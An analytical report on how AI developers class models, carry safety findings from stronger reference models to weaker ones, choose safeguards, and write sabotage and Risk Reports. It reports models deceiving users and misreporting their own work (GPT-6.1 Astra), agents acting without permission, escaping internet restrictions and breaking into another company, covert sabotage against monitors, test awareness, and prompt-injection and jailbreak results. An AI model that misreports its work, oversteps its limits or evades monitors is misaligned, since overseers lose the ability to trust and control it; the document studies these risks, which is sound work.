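Testing also varies a lot among ordinary models. Anthropic classed Opus 4.8 as behind the frontier but tested it far more heavily than Haiku 4.5. For Opus 4.8, it calculated the capability index, studied the model's internal workings and reported outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs. The Opus 4.8 card is almost 250 pages long, compared with about 145 for Sonnet 5 and 39 for Haiku 4.5. Page counts are a crude measure, but Anthropic seems to adjust its effort to the individual model as well as to the model's class. Opus 4.8 was its most capable publicly available model, which may explain the extra work.

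Small changes in wording can exempt a model from closer scrutiny. The first version of the Opus 4.6 card made a commitment covering all future models exceeding Opus 4.5. In February 2026, Anthropic corrected this to "all future frontier models" exceeding Opus 4.5, and said the new text matched its original promise. Under the corrected version, a small model could exceed Opus 4.5 without triggering the commitment if Anthropic didn't consider it a frontier model.

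Other developers' frameworks leave room for the same practice. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the assessment of a larger Pro model could cover a smaller Flash model, as long as the Flash model wasn't materially more capable. OpenAI's framework seems to allow an existing safeguards report to cover a smaller model.

When a company clears a smaller model based on tests of a larger one, outsiders can check that decision only as well as the company's publications about the larger model allow. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's 150-page card for that model with Google's brief overview of its Gemini 3 Pro tests. Google often mentioned a test without giving the result, and he complains that Anthropic withheld some results too. If Google DeepMind relied on the Gemini 3 Pro tests to clear a Flash model, readers would have few figures for comparing the two.

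### What a developer can carry over

Limits on ability are the easiest findings to carry over. Suppose a reference model R falls short of a capability threshold T, and a new model M is no more capable than R in that domain. Then

c(M) ≤ c(R) < T

so M falls short of the threshold too. Anthropic used this argument for Sonnet 5. It had already found that Mythos 5 wasn't close to replacing its research staff and hadn't brought about a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. Sonnet 5 was weaker, so Anthropic concluded that its analysis of Mythos 5 "bounds the case for Sonnet 5".

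Developers can use the same reasoning to conclude that a model has probably crossed a threshold. Anthropic had conservatively treated Sonnet 4.6 as able to help a person with basic training make a known weapon. Sonnet 5 was broadly more capable, so Anthropic treated it as having that ability too. For a different threshold, Anthropic used Mythos 5 as an upper bound on Sonnet 5's capabilities.

These arguments work only if the comparison holds for the ability in question, and there are often exceptions. Anthropic judged Sonnet 5's chemical and biological abilities comparable to those of Opus 4.8, but Sonnet 5 did better on much of a test of predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, was generally less capable than Opus 5, but Anthropic found that it did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos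 5.1 on part of a test on RNA sequences.

Haiku 4.5's results were uneven too. On one long virology task, Anthropic scored it at 0.76 and its reference model, Sonnet 4, at 0.60, but on a second task Haiku 4.5 scored 0.17 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.58. Anthropic examined where Haiku 4.5 had improved, noted that it designed genetic sequences poorly on the second task, and concluded that the results "in aggregate" ruled out a need for stricter safeguards. That conclusion seems reasonable given the second score, but it required expert judgement as well as a comparison of scores.

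When a developer applies its conclusion about a stronger model to a weaker one, that conclusion is also only as reliable as the testing of the stronger model. For novel weapons, Anthropic repeated its conclusion about Opus 4.8 when it assessed Sonnet 5. The biology chapter for Opus 4.8 is organised around automated tests. Anthropic's conclusion about Sonnet 5.5 had better support because it was based on Opus 5.5, which experts had red-teamed.

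#### Behaviour is harder to infer

A less capable model isn't necessarily better behaved or harder to misuse, as Anthropic's results for four models show. The first two rows below measure hacking ability without safeguards. The others measure how often a model refused malicious coding requests, and how often prompt injection attacks succeeded against a model using a web browser without extra protection.

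| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hacking steps completed, out of 16 | 3.07 | 4.18 | 5.56 | 10.80 |
| Software targets on which the model made no scoring progress | 68.4% | 45.5% | 38.5% | 20.0% |
| Malicious coding requests refused | 76.60% | 92.37% | 95.24% | 90.25% |
| Browser attacks that succeeded | 50.7% | 0.93% | 31.5% | 29.7% |

The models rank in the same order on both hacking tests, with Sonnet 4.6 the weakest and Mythos 5 the strongest. Their behaviour does not follow that order. Mythos 5 refused fewer malicious coding requests than Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, and attackers succeeded against it about thirty times as often as against Sonnet 5. Anthropic's product safeguards cut the success rate to 1.2% or less for all four models. Even so, a developer that assumed Sonnet 5 would resist attacks about as well as Mythos 5 would have greatly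 underestimated Sonnet 5's resistance, which in this case is an error in the safe direction.

More capable models do better on some evaluations and worse on others. Anthropic found that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 7.1% chance of succeeding against Haiku 5.5, compared with 1.0% against the much more capable Opus 5.5. When Haiku 5.5 operated a computer through its screen, the figure was 24.4%. In a test of whether models stick to their beliefs under pressure, Sonnet 5 did best, followed by Sonnet 5.5 and then Opus 5.5, the reverse of their order by capability.

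Refusals can also change between generations of the same model line. Haiku 3.5 refused a question about making smallpox virus, while Haiku 4.5 gave a high-level answer with many caveats. Anthropic considered the answer far too vague to be useful to an attacker, but still planned to correct the behaviour. Anthropic found the change by testing Haiku 4.5 and could not have found it from Haiku 3.5's results alone.

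#### Alignment needs fresh evidence

Alignment findings are hard to carry over from one model to another because a less capable model can also be less well aligned. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, but worse than the more capable Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

Anthropic nevertheless rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnets. The model's own results do little to explain the increase. It was better aligned than its predecessor, and in tests it almost never completed a harmful task without an automated monitor noticing. According to the detailed section of the card, Anthropic had raised its estimate with Mythos Preview, left it unchanged for Opus 4.8, and then carried it over to Sonnet 5. The rating seems to reflect when Anthropic released the model more than anything it measured in Sonnet 5.

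The argument for keeping the rating was that Sonnet 5 was significantly less capable than several other Claude models, and so less able to cause harm covertly, and that it didn't appear to have significantly more worrying tendencies. Anthropic could establish much of the first claim from capability scores, but it had to test the model for worrying tendencies. As it later wrote about Haiku 5.5, "a less capable model can still pose this kind of risk".

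Even a test of covert ability can mix up what a model can do with what it is willing to do. With its reasoning hidden from the monitor, Haiku 5.5 succeeded at secret sabotage 6% of the time on one test, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic attributes the low score partly to the monitor catching the model and partly to the model often declining to try. Because the score partly reflects unwillingness, it doesn't set an upper limit on Haiku 5.5's ability. Anthropic reduced this problem in its chemical and biological tests of Sonnet 5 by including a helpful-only version of the model, as it had for Mythos Preview.

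Fresh testing has its own weakness, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Haiku 4.5 showed clear signs of this in 9% of transcripts in its main alignment audit, more than three times the rate for Opus 4.1. Anthropic acknowledged that this left genuine uncertainty. It thought hidden problems were very unlikely, partly because Haiku 4.5 was less capable and partly because it had found encouraging results when it examined the internals of the "similar" Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic hadn't examined Haiku 4.5's own internals, which might have helped, because it wanted to reserve that work for frontier models. It therefore relied on evidence from another model where its direct evidence about Haiku 4.5's alignment was weakest.

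Anthropic did somewhat better with Sonnet 5. It found open signs of test awareness in 6% of runs in its most realistic test, significantly more than in earlier models. It also examined the model's internal representations and found that the model appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had significantly undermined its conclusions, but called the level of test awareness "concerningly high".

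Ordinary models may also be used less before release, which leaves less evidence about them. Anthropic's staff made little use of Sonnet 5 outside tests, so Anthropic learned less than usual about its alignment from monitoring. Anthropic also could not run its new alignment audit on Mythos 5 for comparison. It had withdrawn Mythos 5 in response to a US government export control directive, and the model was unavailable for testing before Sonnet 5's launch. Mythos 5's old capability scores were still useful, but the audit required access to the model itself.

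### When few people can use the reference model

A different objection to reference classes is that releasing a model widely can give many people a dangerous ability, even if its developer has already built a stronger model. Opus 4.8, for example, was available to everyone, while few people outside Anthropic could use its reference model, Mythos Preview.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restricted model adds five percentage points to a malicious user's chance of success, and two such people get access to it. The expected number of extra successful attacks is 0.1. A public model might add only one percentage point, but if a thousand malicious people use it, the expected number is 10. The public model helps each attacker one-fifth as much but causes a hundred times as much expected harm. So even if M is shown to be no more capable than R, releasing M could be riskier unless access and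 safeguards are also similar.

Anthropic accepted part of this point in its misalignment analysis. In the Opus 4.8 card, it noted that general access brings additional risk pathways into scope, and it addressed two of them separately: the model might undermine research at other AI developers, or it might undermine decisions within major governments. These risks arise with wide release because a misaligned model can do little damage inside organisations that don't use it. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.8 did not raise misalignment risk beyond what it had assessed for Mythos Preview.

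For misuse, Anthropic relied mostly on thresholds and safeguards. Whether a model can help a novice make a known weapon doesn't depend on whether a stronger model exists, so classing Opus 4.8 as ordinary didn't exempt it from safeguards. Anthropic explained in the Sonnet 5 card that it scales cyber safeguards to the help a model gives beyond "other widely used models and tools". This baseline differs from the one Anthropic used to decide whether a model pushed the frontier, and it is better for judging the effect of a public release.

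The natural way to judge how much Opus 4.8 added to what the public could do is to compare it with Opus 4.7, the previous model on general release. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 moderately more capable on tests of autonomous work. It was also somewhat more capable on most cyber tests without safeguards, but the two models performed comparably on the cyber tests with safeguards. On those results the increase was modest, so the objection applies more to the method than to this release. A larger increase would have received the same classification as long as the model stayed behind Mythos Preview.

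By July, Anthropic was using a more accessible reference model, Claude Fable 5, which it described as its most capable general-access model. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. This addresses much of the objection, but Fable 5 has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, so comparing the two models' underlying abilities doesn't show whether the public can use those abilities in both.

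In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz complained that Fable 5 passed a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had classed Opus 4.8 as ordinary, but it answered many of those questions, so the quality of its biology testing mattered more than its class would suggest.

Opus 5 answers such questions itself. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article, reported that Anthropic allowed this because it considered Opus 5 less dangerous than Fable 5 in biology and chemistry. The same article reported that Opus 5 scored 61 and Fable 5 scored 60 on a general index of economically useful tasks, so general ability alone would have given little reason to treat the two models differently.

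Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, thinks Anthropic was trying to get "the best of both worlds". Opus 5 was as good as Fable 5 on many practical tasks at half the price, but weaker at cyber attacks and biology, partly because Anthropic had avoided training it on relevant material. If he is right, a developer can deliberately make useful abilities more widely available without spreading dangerous ones as much. The lower price still lets more people afford whatever dangerous ability remains.

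A developer could deal with the problem by comparing each new model with two others. Comparing it with the strongest model the developer has assessed would show whether it has unfamiliar abilities. Comparing it with the strongest model already available to the same users, with that model's safeguards in place, would show what the release adds. For Opus 4.8, the two models would have been Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Anthropic reported comparisons with both, but used only Mythos Preview to decide whether Opus 4.8 advanced the frontier.

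## How safeguards follow from the class

A developer learns how much about a new model is new by comparing it with earlier ones. To choose safeguards, the developer also has to compare it with a fixed standard, because a model no better than its predecessor can still be dangerous if the predecessor was. Usually, evaluators find out what the model can do, the developer checks the findings against its capability thresholds, and the safety framework sets out the measures for each threshold. Someone then decides whether to release the model with those measures in place.

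Claude Opus 4.6 went through these steps in February 2026. After an internal review described in the model's system card, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided that the model had not crossed the next thresholds for weapons or AI research. Anthropic released it with the same level of protection as its recent large models. Anthropic counted the best score from any training snapshot, as it later did with Mythos Preview, so it chose safeguards for a combination of strengths that perhaps no single snapshot had.

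A model's class matters most at the first step, where the developer can apply a finding about a reference model to the new model. That finding then determines which safeguards the new model needs. Anthropic treated both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for helping someone make a known weapon, so Opus 5.5 needed strong biological safeguards whether or not it pushed the frontier. A developer is more likely to need safeguards it hasn't built yet when a model does push the frontier.

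Safeguards also depend on who is using the model, and a model can need them well before anyone decides to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safeguards for three stages: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale when the public uses it.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 models posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe. ASL-2 covered the large models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. The level applied to the whole model,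 even if only one of its abilities qualified it for that level.

In October 2024, Anthropic changed its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to refer to sets of safeguards and split each set into two standards. The deployment standard covers misuse by a model's users, and the security standard covers theft of the model's weights. Each capability threshold could then require its own combination. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon needed both ASL-3 standards. A model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher needed ASL-3 security and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risks of misalignment. It didn't need classifiers that detect questions about weapons. Under the 2023 scheme, both would probably have been "ASL-3 models" with the same requirements.

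Anthropic added further thresholds in March 2025, including the ability to help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, Anthropic said it would introduce new security protections before releasing a model with that ability.

The new meaning of the levels made an earlier promise harder to apply. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) reported that Anthropic had not kept that promise when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise had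 also covered "warning sign evaluations", detailed tests that would show when a model was approaching ASL-4, and Obsolete found none in the newer policy. Anthropic had disclosed the change only in a marked-up PDF linked from its page of past versions. Sorting by individual abilities was more precise, but it removed a simple rule that outsiders could have used to hold the company back.

Since version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, the levels are no longer the main link between abilities and safeguards. Anthropic still has thresholds, such as CB-1 and CB-2, but now uses its Risk Reports to argue that its safeguards are good enough for what its models can do. The first of these reports still included an appendix on ASL-2 and ASL-3 protection.

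Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thinks three parts of the new policy matter most: the Risk Reports, a published safety roadmap, and the points at which senior people can veto a big advance in capabilities. He calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Under the earlier levels, a reader who knew which threshold a model had crossed could look up its required safeguards. Now the reader has to judge whether Anthropic's argument is sound. This is harder, but the new policy allows safeguards that suit the particular model.

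### Stronger safeguards without a verdict

Evaluators often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In precautionary classification, the developer applies the stronger safeguards without determining whether it has.

This can make sense even if the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold. Let p be the probability that it has, H the harm that the safeguards would prevent in that case, and C their cost. On a simple expected-value view, the developer should apply them when

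p × H > C

If p is 20%, the safeguards are worth having as long as the harm they would prevent is more than five times the burden they impose. Safeguards against a weapon that could kill thousands of people easily meet that condition. A developer that waited until it was more than 50% sure would leave many risky models without protection.

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It said it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make weapons, but that it could not clearly rule this out, although it had for every earlier model. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, was also tentative. Obsolete quotes him telling TIME, about the possibility of someone making a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu, that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

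Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released the same day, fell just short of requiring ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said it had ruled out a need for them and released the model under ASL-2. The two models came from the same generation but were released under different safeguards because Anthropic could be more confident that Sonnet 4 didn't need ASL-3.

Anthropic's additional safeguards for Opus 4 targeted only misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* describes several overlapping layers, including "constitutional classifiers" that screen for dangerous material. Anthropic mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. It didn't try to stop someone from extracting a single well-known fact, such as the chemical formula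 for sarin.

To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria and show that it was robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model's weapons-related abilities. Anthropic's report on these safeguards included evidence from large-scale human red teaming, automated tests, a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws) and an assessment of how quickly the company could respond to new jailbreaks. It also included preliminary results from an uplift trial that used a recently discovered jailbreak. This evidence all concerned whether the safeguards worked, which a developer can study without determining whether the model needs them.

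OpenAI has applied its "High" classification in the same way. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a virtual computer, as High in biology and chemistry. According to the system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it treated the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, a first for one of its launches. Again, it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out.

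The main drawback of a precautionary label is that people can easily misread it later. If a developer treats a model as High as a precaution, someone comparing it with the next model may assume that evaluators found it to be High. Anthropic did something close to this when it treated Sonnet 5 as able to help make a known weapon, partly because it had conservatively treated the weaker Sonnet 4.6 that way. That error is fairly harmless because it leads to too many safeguards. A more serious error would be to treat the earlier model's uneventful release as evidence that models above the threshold are safe, when that model may never have been above it.

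### The promise of sabotage reports

A developer can apply stronger safeguards as a precaution only if those safeguards exist and it can afford them. Otherwise, it has to show that the model is below the threshold or withhold it. Anthropic was getting close to this position by late 2025, when it said in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that confidently ruling out the next thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult".

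A model would cross Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could fully do the job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Benchmark scores below a set level were enough to rule this out, but by February 2026 Opus 4.6 had roughly reached that level. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that Opus 4.6 could fully do the job with current or near-future tools and prompting. The survey is useful evidence, but the sample was small and the respondents were judging their own company's product.

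Anthropic reduced how much depended on this judgement. Its large models already had ASL-3 security, so the main missing requirement for a model above the threshold was the written argument about misalignment. In the Opus 4.5 card, the company promised to write sabotage risk reports to that standard for future frontier models exceeding Opus 4.5. A sabotage risk report assesses whether a model might secretly undermine the people or organisations using it, and what would stop it. If Anthropic publishes one for every such model, then, as with precautionary classification, wrongly believing that a model is below the threshold does less damage, because the company has already done the extra work.

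Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, after releasing the model, so outsiders could learn from the report but couldn't challenge it before the release. The company had no equivalent shortcut for the next weapons threshold, CBRN-4, so it still had to conclude that the model fell below that threshold.

On the same day, Anthropic corrected the wording of the promise in the Opus 4.6 card, restoring the word "frontier". The word exempts small models that exceed Opus 4.5 but don't count as frontier models, and the promise doesn't define a frontier model.

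There is a good case for narrowing the promise to frontier models. Once Anthropic had written a report on Opus 4.6, a small model slightly better than Opus 4.5 would probably have had no new abilities to analyse. But sabotage also depends on what a model is inclined to do, and a smaller model can be less well aligned than a larger one. Narrowing the promise also brings back some of the subjective judgement that Anthropic made it to avoid, because someone at the company has to decide which models qualify.

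### OpenAI's Astra and Sol

Some restrictions apply only to a company's strongest models. OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra followed from the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, "Critical". Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the lower "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

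OpenAI restricted work on Astra before it had decided whether the model was Critical. On 7 August 2026, it said that it could not rule this out and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stronger controls, as Reuters reported. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. It also cited the July incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

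Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra. It limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the version for general use refuses advanced cyber requests. The public could therefore still use a "Critical" model, because OpenAI restricted one dangerous set of abilities and released the rest, much as Anthropic had done with Fable and Mythos.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 28 September because of how the model behaved. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes what Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal. She said the model had got worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside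 tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions. The company told the Journal that the pause did not include GPT-6.1 Astra. The cancellation applied to one trained version of Astra. OpenAI still hopes to give the base model (the version before this later training) further reinforcement learning and use it for future GPT-6 models, which could have similar abilities without the same faults.

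OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, whose public description put it close to GPT-6.1 Astra. Sol could be close to Astra in ability without sharing the faults that stopped Astra's release, but OpenAI would need to show that Sol lacks those faults by testing its honesty and respect for limits. The description also doesn't establish which side of the Critical threshold Sol is on. If Astra is only just over the threshold, a slightly weaker model could fall below it and still be nearly as useful to an attacker.

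Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. He has a point, since few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work. For the same reason, the decision doesn't show how OpenAI would handle a model that customers would like but its safety staff wanted to stop.

Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond with a restriction based on class, releasing its small Haiku 5.5 but holding back any new Opus or Mythos model until about the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 in October, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

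### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026 but kept models of that class from the public, partly because Mythos was so good at getting around cybersecurity defences, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. In June it released Fable 5, which passed high-risk questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. Critics objected that the company was quietly downgrading some requests, and Anthropic changed its approach within days. Later that month, the company withdrew both models after the US government cited the risk of a jailbreak, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

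On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced delays covering several things in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed principles for legislation and described steps that Anthropic was already taking voluntarily, four of which applied to new or future models.

| Step | Models covered | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to pretraining | Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
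| Pause in general release | New frontier models, not named in press reports | Until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers |
| Limits on use by staff | One frontier model, not named in press reports | While Anthropic tested it and strengthened monitoring and controls |
| Waiting period before capabilities research | Newly trained models that advance Anthropic's capabilities | 14 days, as an experiment |

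Press reports often confused the pretraining pause with the release pause. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company had delayed the model's release by six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage showing that the six weeks apply to pretraining. The release pause depends on the classifiers and has no fixed length.

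The pretraining delay applies to a model that doesn't exist yet, so Anthropic can't have tested it or compared it with a reference model. It must have decided on stronger protection because of what it expects the model to be able to do. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects that include alignment.

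Nobody has said publicly which finished models the release pause covers. Model 2, an internal model in Anthropic's August Risk Report, is an obvious candidate because it appeared to be stronger than Mythos. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that, as of August, Anthropic had no plan to release it. Its absence from the market therefore isn't evidence of a later pause.

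Amodei wrote that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This implies that the company considers them good enough for the models already on sale, and Rojas reports that Anthropic's existing models stayed available. These included Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which had come out three weeks earlier. Neither Johnson nor Eadicicco says when the pause started, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic released those two models before then or decided that they weren't capable enough for the pause to cover them.

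Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* (2026) reports that smaller research projects also continued during the pretraining delay. The 14-day wait applies only when a newly trained model advances the company's capabilities, and only to research aimed at making later models more capable. Staff can use the new model immediately for alignment and security work. If Anthropic judges that a model doesn't advance the frontier, it can therefore skip the two-week wait as well as some testing. Amodei wants regulators to start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

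Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. The post adds that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the author believes that some delay did occur.

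A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised the possibility that the gap would have happened anyway, because Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and been ready to spend its computing power on the next stage of training. This is plausible, since Anthropic finished training three models between July and October. But reassigning more than 100 people would take a lot of effort just to disguise a routine gap, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

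## Assessing all of a company's models through the most capable one

A system card covers a single release, but a company runs many models at once, including some the public never sees. Anthropic assesses them together in its Risk Reports. For each kind of catastrophe, it analyses one model in depth, usually the most capable, and covers the others briefly near the end of the chapter.

Anthropic (2025) tried this approach in a pilot report on sabotage. Anthropic focused on Claude Opus 4, which it had studied especially closely, but wanted the argument to work for later models with similar abilities and risks. It therefore left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's use after release, presumably because a newer model would have no such record. In a closing section, Anthropic set conditions a later model would have to meet for the report to cover it, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 met them.

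The pilot relied on a well-studied model, whereas the 2026 reports focus on the most capable ones. The most capable models aren't always the well-studied ones, and this difference mattered by August.

### The February 2026 report

Anthropic published its first Risk Report under version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. It described the report as an assessment of "Anthropic's activities as a whole", including models it ran only internally, but almost all of the detailed analysis was about Claude Opus 4.6.

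| Threat | Model analysed in depth | Reason for the choice | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model with access to an organisation's systems | Opus 4.6 | Most capable, and most used inside Anthropic | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Opus 4.6 | Most capable | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4 | Most capable under the stronger (ASL-3) and lighter (ASL-2) safeguards | Very low but not negligible |
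| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Opus 4.6 | Most capable | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The 45-page chapter on sabotage has about three pages on Anthropic's other models, and the chapter on automated research, which METR (2026) reviewed separately, has less than a page. The brief treatment is easier to defend for automated research, because Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate research fully, and if the strongest model can't do the work, weaker ones can't either. This reasoning doesn't work for sabotage, because a weaker model can be less well aligned.

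### Choosing a model for each threat

Sonnet 4 is in the table because an attacker's chances depend on a model's safeguards as well as its abilities. Anthropic found Sonnet 4 noticeably weaker than Opus 4.6 in biology and chemistry. But Opus 4.6 had the classifiers and other defences of ASL-3, while Sonnet 4 relied much more on its training to refuse harmful requests. If Opus 4.6 is safe partly because of its classifiers, its safety isn't evidence that a model without them is safe, so Anthropic assessed the two groups separately.

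A simple formula shows how the weaker model could be the more dangerous one. Suppose n people try to misuse a model, its full help would raise each person's chance of success by u, and its safeguards stop a share b of them. The expected number of extra successful attacks is

n × u × (1 − b)

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 people try to misuse each of two models. The stronger model would raise each person's chance of success by 10 percentage points, but its safeguards stop 95 of the 100, so the expected number of extra attacks is 0.5. The weaker model would raise each person's chance by only 2 points, but its safeguards stop only 50, so the expected number is 1.

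For each threat, a developer should examine the model that is most dangerous given its actual safeguards and use. It may need to examine one model for the risk of misuse by the public and another for the risk of sabotage by the developer's own AI agents.

How a model is used matters more for sabotage than for other risks. Anthropic thinks serious sabotage is very unlikely if models can't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely review their work. It thinks sabotage would be highly plausible if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, as a senior engineer might. Opus 4.6 was both Anthropic's most capable model and the one its staff used most, so one analysis could cover both capability and use. If staff had done most of their work with an older, less closely monitored model, Anthropic would have needed to examine that one too.

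Choosing the most capable model takes judgement, even within a group that shares the same safeguards. Haiku 4.5 had the same lighter safeguards as Sonnet 4 but had beaten it on one virology task, so Sonnet 4's results didn't set an upper limit for every skill in the group.

The company also has to know which safeguards are actually in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters had been off for eleven months of these chats. Anthropic disclosed this in the August report and downgraded its own February safety verdict. The February analysis used Opus 4.6 to represent strong models with filters and Sonnet 4 to represent weaker models without them. If the contractors were using models that were supposed to have ASL-3 protection, the analysis left out an important case, a strong model without its filters.

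Contractors are probably less likely than the general public to want a biological weapon, and a company can vet them. But Anthropic would have had to make that argument explicitly, because it couldn't rely on filters that weren't running.

### What a Risk Report has to cover

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect shortly before the August report, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover every model publicly available on its coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication.

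The policy requires a Risk Report to cover an internal model only if, by the time of publication, Anthropic has determined that the model can pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed the risks from models in a previous Risk Report. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic can voluntarily include other models, but doing so doesn't extend its commitments to them.

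The internal rule leaves out chemical and biological weapons, which makes some sense because outsiders can't normally misuse a model that only the company's staff can reach. But keeping a model internal only reduces the risk, since an employee or contractor with access could still misuse it, as could someone who stole its weights.

Anthropic releases models quickly enough that three to six months is a long time between reports, so the policy also requires the separate analyses described earlier. These cover public models that are significantly more capable and internal models that are significantly riskier, with a 30-day deadline for the internal models.

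Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview's alignment risk is an example of analysis between Risk Reports. Anthropic published it separately in April 2026 as part of its implementation of version 3. Readers would otherwise have had to wait until August for that kind of assessment in a Risk Report. In the assessment, Anthropic acknowledged errors of its own that it didn't consider a significant safety risk at Mythos Preview's level of ability, but said the same standard of rigour wouldn't be good enough for more capable models.

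The rules for internal models use two baselines. To decide whether an internal model belongs in the next Risk Report, Anthropic compares it with models in earlier Risk Reports. To decide whether the 30-day rule applies, it compares the model with everything it has publicly analysed, including models covered only in system cards. An internal model might therefore be far riskier than anything in the last Risk Report but only slightly riskier than a model Anthropic released a month ago. Such a model would have to appear in the next report, but Anthropic wouldn't have to publish anything about it sooner.

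The 30 days also start when Anthropic makes its determination about the model, which may be well after staff begin using it. The policy sets no deadline for that determination. In the next report, Anthropic must explain how it made any earlier decisions to use such models internally and whether those decisions still look reasonable. Outsiders can then examine this account, though possibly months later.

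Anthropic published its August report on 14 August, 30 days after the coverage date of 15 July, which is the longest gap it allows itself. Claude Opus 5 came out between those dates, so the report didn't have to cover it. By the end of November, Anthropic had released at least five more models, and the next Risk Report isn't due until the middle of February 2027.

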